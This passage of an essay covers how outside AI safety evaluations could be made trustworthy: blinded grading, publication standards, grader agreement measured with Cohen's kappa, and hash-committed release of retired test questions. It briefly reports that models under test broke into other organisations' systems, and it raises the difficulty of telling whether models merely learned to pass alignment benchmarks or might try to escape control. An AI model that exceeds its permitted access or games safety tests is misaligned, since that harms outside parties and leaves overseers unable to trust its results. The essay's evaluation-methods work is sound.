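Biderman's proposal would also be fairly easy to adopt. The evaluator could run the same prompts on several models, remove the names, shuffle the answers and give them to graders who had not handled the runs. The comparison models could be open-weight ones, which the evaluator can run on its own machines. Graders might still recognise a model by its style, so the evaluator should test the blinding by asking them to guess which model wrote each answer and checking that they do no better than chance.

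### Access and evidence

Leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations when Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked in September 2026 how to make sure the results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence applies to the pilot, which gave AVERI a safer way to question a proprietary model but, without published results, gave the public no evidence of how that model behaves.

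Even a published score would need explanation. OpenAI recommends that reports by outside evaluators state the claim the test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. The claim might be about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* likewise starts by identifying the exact claim. A score from the pilot could have supported a claim about prompts like AILuminate's, but not a general claim that Gemini is safe.

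Much of the relevant evidence is already secret, even without an enclave. In summer 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents but points out that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. If an outside evaluator had been involved but bound by confidentiality, only one more organisation would have known.

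Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor who applied an unproven test in private would be asking people to rely on such judgement.

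She argues for public evidence, which an evaluator can often provide while keeping the questions secret. The proposal in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the pilot. Taylor, who set up the NIST centre now called CAISI, wants regular checks against safety benchmarks that are themselves "public and interpretable". Anyone could examine such a benchmark, but developers could also train on it. Using both kinds of test is sensible because they fail in different ways. Outsiders can check the questions and grading of a public test, while a hidden test shows whether the public score holds up on questions the developer has not seen.

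### What an evaluator could publish safely

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, treats openness as the default in *What information should AI evaluators share?* At minimum, evaluators should publish the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the result's limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous material, successful attack techniques and questions that could end up in training data.

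By this standard, Trask and colleagues could have published more without exposing a prompt. They name the model and the hazards, but not the number of prompts or the settings that control how the model answers. They list their own affiliations but do not discuss the partners' interests.

ISED also calls for almost every result to include a confidence interval. But the interval would not show whether questions had leaked, the answer key had mistakes, or a grader was consistently too strict.

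When developers publish their methods, outsiders can catch some problems without seeing the questions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* shows that developers often change how they run a test. Anthropic switched several times between averaging five and ten attempts on GPQA, a set of science questions. On the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI used the most common of 64 answers for its o1 model but the most common of eight for o3. Readers can allow for such changes when developers disclose them, but OpenAI does not state the number of attempts for many of its results.

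A common format for evaluation records would make omissions easier to spot. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared collection of evaluation records that can include a model's answer to each prompt. Contributors may leave fields blank, so an evaluator could submit a record of a secret test that omits only the prompts, and readers would see what was missing.

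Results on a secret test are harder to reproduce than results on a public one. A second evaluator could rerun the approved program on the same encrypted questions to check the score. That would expose a false report or a faulty run, but it would miss a badly written question, which would produce the same wrong result both times. Writing a new set of questions to the same specification would be a stronger check, but much more expensive.

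#### A second grader

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. An enclave could run two grading programs and release only how often they agreed. When people grade the answers, as in the pilot, a second group could read them under the same confidentiality terms.

Raw agreement would be a poor measure here, again because unsafe responses are rare. If two graders each marked 4% of answers as unsafe at random, they would agree on 92.3% of all answers by luck alone. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

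κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who agreed on 95% of answers would have a kappa of only about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. An evaluator should publish kappa or, more simply, the number of answers that both graders, one grader or neither marked as unsafe. But two graders can also share a mistake, especially if they follow the same flawed rule.

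#### Retired questions

Publishing old questions would let outsiders judge the wording and the grading, but they would need to know that the evaluator had not picked its best ones. To show this, the evaluator could publish a hash of each question before the test, computed from the question, its grading rule and a random number that would stop anyone from confirming a guess at the text. After the result came out, a public lottery could choose which questions to reveal, and anyone could check them against the hashes.

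A modest sample of questions would be enough to find common faults. If 5% of the questions were flawed, a random 50 would include at least one flawed question 92% of the time. If only 1% were flawed, the chance would fall to about 40%. The evaluator could not reuse those 50 questions, and ISED warns that developers can generate new training data from any questions an evaluator releases. ISED leaves open how much of a test to withhold, but says the risk falls substantially only if the evaluator withholds a large proportion.

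Outsiders can already inspect prompts similar to AILuminate's hidden ones, because MLCommons publishes practice prompts drawn from the same pool. If reviewers found faults in 20 of 400 practice prompts, they could estimate that about 3% to 8% of the official hidden prompts had such faults. The estimate would be less reliable for the pilot's prompts, which came from a separate reserve set.

Some of the pilot's prompts concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and may never be safe to publish. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they created and checked such material, perhaps with made-up examples, and to show the real questions only to vetted recipients who need them. Another government institute could review Singapore's prompts as a vetted recipient and publish its opinion. The public still could not check the questions, but it could rely on two institutions instead of one.
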